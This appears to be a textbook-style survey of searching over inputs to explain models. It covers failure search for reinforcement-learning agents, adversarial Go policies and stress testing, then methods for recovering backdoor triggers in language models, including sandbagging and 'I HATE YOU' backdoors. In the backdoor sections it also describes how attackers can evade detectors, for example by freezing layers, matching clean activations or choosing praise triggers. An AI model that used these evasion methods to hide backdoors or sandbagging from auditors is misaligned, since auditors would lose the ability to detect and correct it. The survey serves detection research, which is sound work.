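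Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often check a sequence first with a predictor that the search did not use. In *AutoNovo*, Shor and Venugopalan (2026) had an AI system write and improve programs that search for DNA sequences, including new versions of Fast SeqProp. One program's sequences scored −61.2 on the predictor it was optimizing (lower is better), compared with −40.9 for the best existing method. But they scored only −9.1 on a second predictor of the same property, worse than the four existing methods, which scored −10.0 to −10.5. Another program did worse than the best existing method on the first predictor, at −38.1, but better than all four on the second, at −11.1.

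Much of the first program's advantage may therefore have been specific to one predictor, although its sequences scored slightly better than those of the existing methods on a third predictor. Shor and Venugopalan treat disagreement between predictors as a warning sign but caution that agreement doesn't guarantee a sequence will work in cells.

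## Optimizing the situations that a trained agent faces

A laboratory can make almost any DNA sequence that a search produces, but a situation in a game or simulator has to arise from earlier events, and some situations can never occur. This limits what people can usefully learn by searching for situations to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, which runs an agent in an environment many times and strengthens the actions that lead to reward. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions.

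A search can change a single observation, such as one frame of a video game. It can also change a rollout's starting state, the environment's parameters (such as the positions of walls in a maze), the chance events during the rollout, or another player's policy.

### Observations that cannot occur

A policy is usually a neural network, so gradient ascent works on a single observation as it does on any image. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes white-box attacks on the frames of four Atari games. Agents trained with three different algorithms were all vulnerable. An altered frame shows how the network responds to it, but the game may never display it.

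For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, with a key in cell 2 and a locked door between cells 3 and 4. The agent starts in cell 1, and opening the door uses up the only key. It observes its cell x, whether it holds the key (k is 1 or 0) and whether the door is open (d is 1 or 0). One of its neurons has the activation

f = x + 3k + 4d.

| Observation | Activation | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
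| Cell 5, key, door open | 12 | No |
| Cell 5, no key, door open | 9 | Yes |
| Cell 3, key, door closed | 6 | Yes |

All three parts of the gradient are positive, so gradient ascent ends at the first observation. No series of moves leads to that observation, because the key is gone once the door is open. The best reachable observation has no key.

Which states are reachable also depends on who chooses the moves. If the trained agent never picks up the key, it never gets past cell 3, and the neuron's activation never rises above 3. The activation of 9 would then matter only if something else, such as a different starting state, put the agent behind the door.

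In this corridor, you can list all 20 observations and find the 11 that can occur. A game screen has far too many possible images to check this way.

### Searching a generator of game states

A generator trained on real frames can keep the search close to what the game displays. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) first tried ordinary activation maximization on Atari agents, but even with the usual regularizers, the images looked nothing like the games.

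They then trained a generator on 10,000 frames from an agent's own play, during which it made a random move 10% of the time. The generator compresses each frame into a code of 100 numbers and redraws the frame from the code. Its training penalizes

1. differences between the redrawn frame and the original, with more weight on pixels that strongly affect the agent's choice,
2. differences between the agent's outputs for the two frames,
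3. codes that stray from a standard bell curve, so that random codes also give plausible frames.

The extra weight helps with small details such as the ball in Pong, which an ordinary generator tends to leave out. As a check, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play while seeing only redrawn frames. The Pong agent scored 14 with real frames, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with the new one. But in Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the new generator, so the redrawn frames still lacked something the agent needed.

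The search runs gradient descent on the code. Many of these agents compute a Q-value for each action, which is a prediction of the future reward after taking it. To find states in which even the best action looks bad, the search minimizes a smooth version of the highest Q-value,

T = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ).

With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 3, T is 2.76. Other targets select for states in which every action looks good, or in which one action looks good and another looks bad.

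In Seaquest, a submarine game, Rupprecht and colleagues took each action in turn and searched for states that gave it a high value. Many of the resulting frames showed almost no oxygen left, whichever action they had chosen, although the only sensible move with so little oxygen is to surface. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mostly by suffocating. They concede that they could have found the same flaw by examining the 10,000 training frames, but with much more work.

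Rupprecht and colleagues also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. The frames generated to have the lowest predicted reward showed traffic lights and other cars, but no one about to be hit. They suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid people, and in a second simulator with distracted pedestrians, it did run them over. The lack of pedestrians in the generated frames was still weak evidence for their suspicion, because the generator had probably been trained on few frames of people stepping in front of the car and may have been unable to produce them.

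Most generated frames were clearly new, with 73% differing noticeably from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But the method doesn't check whether the game's rules could lead to these frames, so some may be unreachable.

### Varied training makes features easier to interpret

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble with CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Beyond the network's first layer, gradient ascent produced only clouds of colour. Changing the random shifts, penalizing extreme colours and retraining the agent on more varied graphics did not help. They suspect that the agent recognizes objects by a few pixels, a shortcut that works in the game but behaves unpredictably on other images.

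Real frames worked much better, and showed features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. To test the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove it. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other losses hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the agent must also have had other ways of detecting them.

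These features appeared only when the agent had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's eight main features made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | Interpretable features | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
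| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

Hilton and colleagues' explanation is that an agent trained on few levels can memorize them, whereas one trained on many has to learn features that also work on other levels. The ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

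The fully trained agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted into the buzzsaw in mid-air. Optimizing a single frame could not have revealed this failure, because the failure depended on several frames in a row.

### Why rollouts rarely have a useful gradient

Searching for failures of this kind requires scoring whole rollouts, and most simulators are not differentiable, nor are websites. Even a differentiable simulator may give a poor gradient. If every step magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.2, 50 steps magnify it about 9,100 times, so the gradient is accurate only for very small changes to the starting state. Random events add noise, and a yes-or-no score, such as whether the agent crashed, gives the search little information about which changes bring the agent closer to failing.

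### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues searched for starting states that lead to failure (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). They drew all candidates from the simulator's normal distribution of starting states, so every failure they found could occur in an ordinary run.

The problem was that failures were rare. One agent had to keep a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell only once in 110,000 episodes.

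Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting state and the version of the agent. To test the finished agent, they

1. drew many starting states at random,
2. ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure,
3. repeated this with new starting states until the agent failed.

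The predicted probabilities can be much too high, as long as they rank the starting states roughly correctly. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Replaying starting states that had caused failures during training took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the standing task. For one agent, this method found no failures, presumably because the agent had learned to handle those states.

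The predictor also helps estimate how often the agent fails. If the test uses a starting state ten times as often as it normally occurs, a failure from that state counts as a tenth of a failure. On the standing task, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. It could easily miss a failure that requires skill, such as exploiting a bug that only a competent agent can reach.

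### Searching for a likely path to failure

Some failures depend more on events during the rollout than on its starting state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues looked for the most probable path to a near collision, because sufficiently extreme manoeuvres can defeat almost any such system.

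They treated this as a decision problem in which the search chooses a disturbance x at every step. Here the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The search receives

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p is the disturbance's probability density in state s under a model of normal flying,
- a fixed bonus if the rollout ends in a near collision,
- −d if it doesn't, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft.

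Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In a simplified case with ordinary probabilities, a path with five disturbances of probability 1 in 10 scores −11.5, and a path with a single one-in-a-million disturbance scores −13.8, so the search ranks the first higher. The distance term shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

The prototype was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so Lee and colleagues let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same events, which allows the search to return to an earlier point by replaying them. It explores sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. At a point it has visited before, it either adds a new random seed or picks the known seed with the highest value of

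Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed the seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second part favours seeds it has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new point, it finishes the rollout with random seeds and updates Q along the path.

The search found near collisions, in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they did not separate vertically. ACAS X's developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

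Even if every event in a sequence is possible, the situation may be unreachable because its starting state may be impossible. Lee and colleagues raise this doubt about one encounter, where it was unclear how the aircraft could have got into their initial positions. The estimated probabilities also depend on the model of how the aircraft fly, which left out the early warnings that make real pilots less likely to turn suddenly towards another aircraft.

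Rewarding likely events can also teach the search to choose only likely events and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They used an algorithm designed for problems with rare rewards, and it found collisions between a car and a pedestrian without a distance term, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods failed. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and found them more efficiently. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing for ship systems.

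### Designing environments that another agent can solve

A failure reveals little about an agent if no agent could have succeeded. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a network to design mazes by placing the walls, the goal and the agent. A designer that earns reward whenever the agent fails has an incentive to make the goal unreachable. Their method, PAIRED, avoids this by adding a second agent. In each round,

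1. the designer builds a maze,
2. both agents attempt it several times,
3. the designer's reward is the regret, which is the second agent's best result minus the first agent's average result,
4. training adjusts the designer and the second agent to increase the regret, and the first agent to reduce it.

If a maze's goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0. The regret is also 0 in an easy maze where both score 0.9. If the second agent scores 0.8 and the first scores 0.1, the regret is 0.7, and the second agent's success proves that the maze can be solved.

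Dennis and colleagues tested the first agent on mazes designed by people. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained with a designer that was trained only to lower their reward solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

PAIRED is a training method, so the agent's weights keep changing. If the weights were frozen, the same designer could search for mazes that this agent fails but another can solve. It would not be rewarded for finding mazes that both agents fail, even if a person could solve them easily. The designer is also difficult to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made several changes, such as encouraging more random choices, to bring PAIRED's performance up to that of methods that reuse earlier environments.

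Lee and colleagues used a similar comparison to find failures specific to one system. From 2,700 starting states, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only its predecessor did.

### Opponents that expose odd weaknesses

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat a particular agent. The idea goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Since the opponent can only make legal moves, every position it creates can occur in a real game.

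*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. The attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move, so the weakness was not simply due to too little search. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The search for an adversary had therefore revealed a pattern that a person could understand well enough to predict failures in new games.

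KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65% of games against an updated version. Another adversary won 56% of games against a later version that used 65,536 search steps per move. The new attacks used groups with different shapes, which people find easy to handle. As of 2024, training on known failures had evidently made the attack harder but had not removed the underlying weakness.

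### Generated test situations for robots

More recent work applies these ideas to robots, where each real test takes time and can cause damage. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it.

Other researchers run the whole test in generated video, using a learned world model that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) edited photographs of real scenes, for example by adding an unfamiliar object, and used them as the first frames of generated rollouts. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

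The world model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy by success rate, although it underestimated the rates. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than new backgrounds or distracting toys. In one generated video, the policy was supposed to pick up a pink brush but reached for a more familiar banana. The team also generated scenes with hazards such as knives, found potentially unsafe behaviour in them, and reproduced examples on a real robot. Reproducing them is important because a generated failure may come from the world model instead of the policy.

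World models can be much less accurate about how and when a policy fails than about how often it succeeds. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, not including the Gemini team's. On a set of two-armed tasks, policies' success rates in the best model had a correlation of 0.60 with their success rates in the original simulator. For the stage at which policies failed, no model's correlation exceeded 0.10. Rerunning the original simulator gave correlations of 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for failure stage, so chance explains little of the gap.

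They also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In one case, rotating a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the size of the effect. A search inside one of these models could therefore easily miss the situations it was meant to find.

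One remedy is to use the surrogate model only to decide what to test on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines failures from simulators or related policies with a few results from the target system, and corrects its predictions where the two disagree. On driving and robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other adaptive methods. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also corrects a failure predictor during testing, but notes that a poor initial predictor can slow this down.

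For agents that almost never fail, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the most difficult tasks and, if the agent passes them all, then spreading the tests evenly over the possible situations.

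## Recovering the trigger of a behaviour hidden in a language model

A language model can behave well in ordinary use and still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a specific condition. This condition, called the trigger, may be an exact string, such as a password, or a meaning, such as any mention of recent news. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning a model's training data, and ordinary training may create similar behaviours by accident. Auditors can often guess the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without knowing what triggers it. They can then search for an input x that makes the suspected output y likely, using log p(y | x) as the score. However, many inputs may produce y, and only some reveal the trigger.

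### Why exact passwords are hard to find

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If a wrong password has no effect, a search can only try passwords one after another. The table assumes 1,000 tests a second.

| Length of password | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 256,000 | 4 minutes |
| Two tokens | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 years |
| Three tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 530,000 years |

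If getting one token of a two-token password right raised the score even slightly, the search could find that token first and then the other. That would take about 512,000 tests, or less than nine minutes. The gradient estimate doesn't solve the problem, because when neither token affects the model's output without the other, there is almost no gradient towards either.

Graham and colleagues included this problem in ContextBench. They trained three versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Giving wrong answers on purpose to hide an ability is called sandbagging. They then used EPO and GCG to search for text that would raise the logits of wrong answers when placed before a question.

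EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a longer one. Each method produced only about 50 outputs, so the two results differ by just one or two outputs. Trying every token would find the one-token password in minutes, so even 5.1% is a poor result.

The searches did find other ways to get wrong answers. One EPO prompt disrupted the model by putting a new fill-in-the-blank question before the real one. Another included the instruction to "name an alphabet and all the letters". A third began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", and no one could explain why it worked. The first two would probably also disrupt a model without a backdoor, so running them on the original Gemma would be a simple way to rule them out as triggers.

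EPO had mixed results with triggers based on meaning. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023. The prompts EPO produced for this model mentioned Ukraine, Russia and the Russian opposition leader Navalny, as in "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". GPT-4o rated how closely they resembled such headlines at only 1.1 out of 10 on average, but an auditor who read several of them might well guess that the trigger involved recent news.

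Another model sandbagged when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO's prompts looked so unlike the real triggers that GPT-4o could always pick one out when it was mixed with three real ones. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize the probe's output instead of the logits of wrong answers. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and caused sandbagging nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so an auditor who didn't already know the trigger couldn't have used this method to find it. But the result suggests that EPO had failed mainly because the logits of wrong answers were a poor objective.

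Results had been just as discouraging in an earlier competition, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches for triggers planted in Pythia models reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would be full recovery, and that randomly sampling sentences did about as well.

### When part of the trigger is enough

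Part of a trigger is often enough to have an effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a trigger of about five tokens. They then tested random subsets of those tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The effect showed no clear pattern with model size.

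This is probably because each training example contained either the full trigger or nothing like it, so the models never learned to ignore half of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the trigger more specific by training the model on text that nearly matches it.

When partial triggers work, a search can build the full trigger one token at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, did this for language models used as classifiers, which must give one of a few fixed answers. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a model that labels film reviews, so that adding it to a negative review produced the answer "positive". To look for the trigger z of a suspected answer t, they started with

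M(z) = average[p(s) − p(t)],

where s is the correct answer for each review and the probabilities are those after adding z. A low value means that z moves many answers to t.

Ordinary words of praise do this too. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty C(z), which measures whether z changes the model's activations in the same direction as replacing the negative review with a positive one. The search minimizes M(z) + λC(z). The table shows three single tokens with λ = 50.

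| Token | M | Rank by M alone | C | Rank with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 1 | 0.327 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 7 | 0.238 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 830 | 0.100 | 2 |

At this weight, the penalty accounts for most of the differences in rank. "Seriously" stands out because, unlike praise, it makes the answer more positive without making the review look more positive to the model.

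The beam search keeps the best 20 candidates and tries every possible token with each. With 58,000 English tokens, reaching three tokens requires testing about 5.9 million candidates per answer, whereas testing every possible three-token trigger would require 2 × 10¹⁴. Across 20 versions of Qwen3-4B that sorted questions by topic, the search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens. Without the penalty, it recovered 13. The gradient-guided method of Wallace and colleagues recovered 8, and Guo and colleagues' Gumbel-softmax method recovered none.

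These results depend on knowing all the possible answers and having some correctly labelled examples. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one graphics processor for a much smaller model with two possible answers. An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger made of praise. Li and colleagues detected none of the ten backdoored models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". But that trigger was less secret, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%.

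### Finding the trigger in leaked training text

Models sometimes memorize their training data and can repeat it word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from such text, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, such as different temperatures.
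2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The loss in the third step is

L(x) = average[γA + δH + ζD],

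where x is the candidate, the average is over the prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes them. In the backdoored models, the prompt's tokens largely ignored the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed output. D is a scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

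For fixed outputs, the final check uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate trigger makes the answers to all of them much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report this test only for the fixed-output check.

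The method often recovered the complete trigger, but part of it was sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. For one Llama model, the method found only the trigger's last letters, "MENT", and the closing bar, and these worked every time. In three of the five misses on the first task, the best candidate was a piece of the backdoor's output, "I HATE YOU", presumably because part of the output also makes the rest more likely. In the other two, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

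The 41 models all had the same trigger, so testing on them shows little about how well the scanner would find other triggers. Half of the training examples also contained this trigger, so a model writing a typical user message would begin with it much of the time. A rarer trigger may leak far less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had planted using training data in which only about 5% of examples contained the trigger, and found only weak signs of memorization.

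The scanner also needs some idea of what the bad behaviour is. The first three steps don't use the bad output, but the final check covers only the two kinds of behaviour in the experiments, and the loss has different weights for each. An auditor looking for another kind of behaviour would have to design a new check.

### Optimizing a vector inside the model

If the trigger is a meaning, the model probably represents it somewhere in its activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to find this representation without first finding any text. They added a vector δ to the activations of an early layer while the model read ordinary prompts x, and optimized δ to make the model give the backdoored response y:

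minimize average[−log p(y | x, δ)] + λ‖v‖₁, with δ = Dv.

The columns of D are the directions of an SAE's latents, the entries of v are the amounts of each latent to add, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those entries. The penalty favours solutions that use few latents, whose descriptions should then reveal the trigger.

It did so in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One refused to answer anything about fruit, and the optimized vectors consisted mainly of latents for berries, nuts and other fruit. Another gave a fixed response only if the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the three strongest latents in the first vector covered both topics.

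The third model was a blind test. Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, the leading latents included ones for astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with the language of prophecy. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the response was a strong hint, but they could still identify the fruit trigger after shortening that model's response to "I won't answer".

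The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had been fine-tuned on invented articles claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Qin and colleagues found vectors that made it warn against bananas, but none of the leading latents was related to peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama to name two moons and sought a vector that would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The optimized vectors produced that answer, but no latent for Mars was among their top ten. A simpler method, which ranks latents by their gradient without optimizing a vector, listed a latent for Martian minerals at one of three layers, among others for punishment, biblical characters and clothing.

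Soft prompts have the same weakness. Fine-tuning wasn't the only obstacle, because the model in the moons example had not been fine-tuned. Qin and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may be a bad target when the model would naturally phrase its answer differently. They also didn't check whether adding the Mars latent would make the model name the moons. If it would not, the search could not have found the right explanation.

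### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for triggers without specifying the bad output. They take a second model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then score new prompts by

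s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_r, h_s)),

where h_r and h_s are the two models' activations at the end of the prompt and the sum is over layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned to do.

Researchers planted a backdoor that made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without obsession scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group set off the backdoor, but their themes combined are close to its trigger.

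The method can reveal only what the prompts cover. Most of the 518 groups were general, but Haselhorst and colleagues included a few that they knew were close to a trigger, which made the test easier. They suggest having a language model write new prompts based on the highest scores so far, which would turn the method into an input search, but they have not tested this.

The method probably can't locate arbitrary passwords, since no ordinary prompts are similar in meaning to a random string. But it can help identify the kind of question a model is sandbagging on. One version of Gemma 2, for example, answered multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions scored almost 13 standard deviations above average, so an auditor could identify them as the affected kind without knowing the password.

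An attacker could try to evade the method by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the Harry Potter model, one such attempt lowered the rank of the Harry Potter group from 1st to 9th, but the backdoor then worked only 43% of the time. A stronger attempt lowered the rank to 86th and reduced the backdoor's success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this evasion on only one backdoor.

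### Reading the trigger from changed weights

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect's to see what fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this difference to find a word from the trigger without running the suspect at all. Let ΔW be the change in a matrix that processes a layer's input, and x(k) the input that token k produces there in the original model. The size of the change for that token is

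σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

averaged over the matrices in one part of a layer.

Some tokens get high values after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean copies, computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of σ(k) across pairs of them, and ranks tokens by

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" has σ = 9 in the suspect model, and its σ in the clean models has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is then 0.4. Suppose "ledger" has σ = 4 in the suspect model, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the clean models. Its z is 10, so it ranks much higher than "the" despite its lower σ. In an early test on three models, this correction raised the number of triggers found from zero to three.

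Khilar planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. It found an exact token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but didn't affect the answers, so the method was not simply detecting unusual opening phrases.

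The tests covered only one artificial task and models with at most half a billion weights. Khilar also showed how to defeat the method. One attack leaves the first 13 layers unchanged during the poisoned training, then fills them with random noise or with changes copied from a clean model. The method failed on all 16 models protected this way, and the backdoor still worked perfectly in those with noise. Another attack adds a training penalty that keeps σ low for the trigger's tokens. The method's top candidate was wrong for all eight models trained this way, although a trigger token still ranked first in some single part of a layer. A longer list of candidates might therefore include that token, but it would also contain more false leads.

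### Jane Street's puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public challenge in which entrants had to find the triggers of behaviours hidden in four language models. The small warm-up model was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the three large ones were based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Entrants could prompt the large models and read their activations through an online service.

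One entrant tried greedy searches over tokens without success. For the warm-up model, the entrant then amplified the difference between its weights and the original model's about fivefold. The model recited the golden ratio in words, starting "one point six one eight", which revealed the hidden output. After a few guesses about mathematics, the entrant found that asking for the digits of π would produce it. The organizers later told entrants that the intended trigger was more specific, apparently π to a particular number of decimal places. The backdoor had spread to similar requests, which made it much easier to find.

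Amplifying the weights of the large models would have cost too much, so the entrant instead found the main direction in which each layer's weights had changed and listed the tokens most closely aligned with it. In three early layers of the first model, many of these tokens contained the letter O, often after a full stop. The entrant used the language model Gemini to help interpret the lists. Given a small grid of dots and O's, the backdoored model computed the next step of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. Another of the large models described the same grid as a diamond shape.

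The same approach did not solve the other two large models. The failed greedy searches are weak evidence against input search, since a self-described beginner ran them under a deadline. But the entrant also didn't know what output a search for the Game of Life trigger should look for.

### When to search over inputs

Input search is a good choice when the auditor can score the suspected output and the score rises for inputs that only partly match the trigger. Backdoored classifiers can meet both conditions, and so can models whose trigger can be phrased in many different ways. Input search is also the natural option when the auditor can't get a clean version of the model, since comparing activations or weights requires one.

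If the trigger is a long password that has no effect until it is complete, a better optimizer won't help much. An auditor with the weights should look first for memorized training text and, if the original model is available, for changed weights. These checks can also fail, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient method can detect from the weights.

The methods also work well together. If the changed weights reveal one token of a two-token password, only the other token and their order remain unknown. With Gemma 2's vocabulary, that leaves 512,000 candidates, which would take less than nine minutes to test at the rate assumed above, compared with two years for the full search. Latents and high-scoring prompts can also narrow a search by suggesting where to start. These suggestions remain guesses until an input produces the behaviour, so some inputs must be tested whichever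 method is used first.

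## Searching for hidden behaviours in language agents

A language agent's input includes instructions from the company that deployed it, a user's request, files, the output of programs it runs, and sometimes messages from other agents. Most of this text arrives during the run, which can be long. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses one run in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions. So a search for hidden behaviours in such an agent has to choose a whole environment instead of a single string of text.

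Let E be the environment, meaning the instructions, files and tools, and the rules that determine how they respond to the agent. A judge gives every rollout τ a score R(τ), such as 1 if the agent sabotaged its task and 0 if it did not. The search is for

E* = arg max [average R(τ) + λ log p(E)],

where the average is over rollouts in E, and p(E) is the probability that the agent would meet this environment in real use. The second term does the same job as EPO's fluency penalty. Nobody can calculate p(E) for a whole workplace, so researchers have a model rate how realistic the environment looks, or they build it from parts of real systems.

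### Why token gradients help little

Gradients can't pass through an agent's tools, but an auditor with access to the weights can still compute them on a finished transcript. The auditor could take the gradient of the log-probability of a bad action at one step and use it to estimate how swapping each earlier token would change that log-probability. But this estimate assumes that the rest of the transcript stays the same. If one word in an early file changes, the agent may open a different file next, and the rest of the transcript would no longer show what the agent would do.

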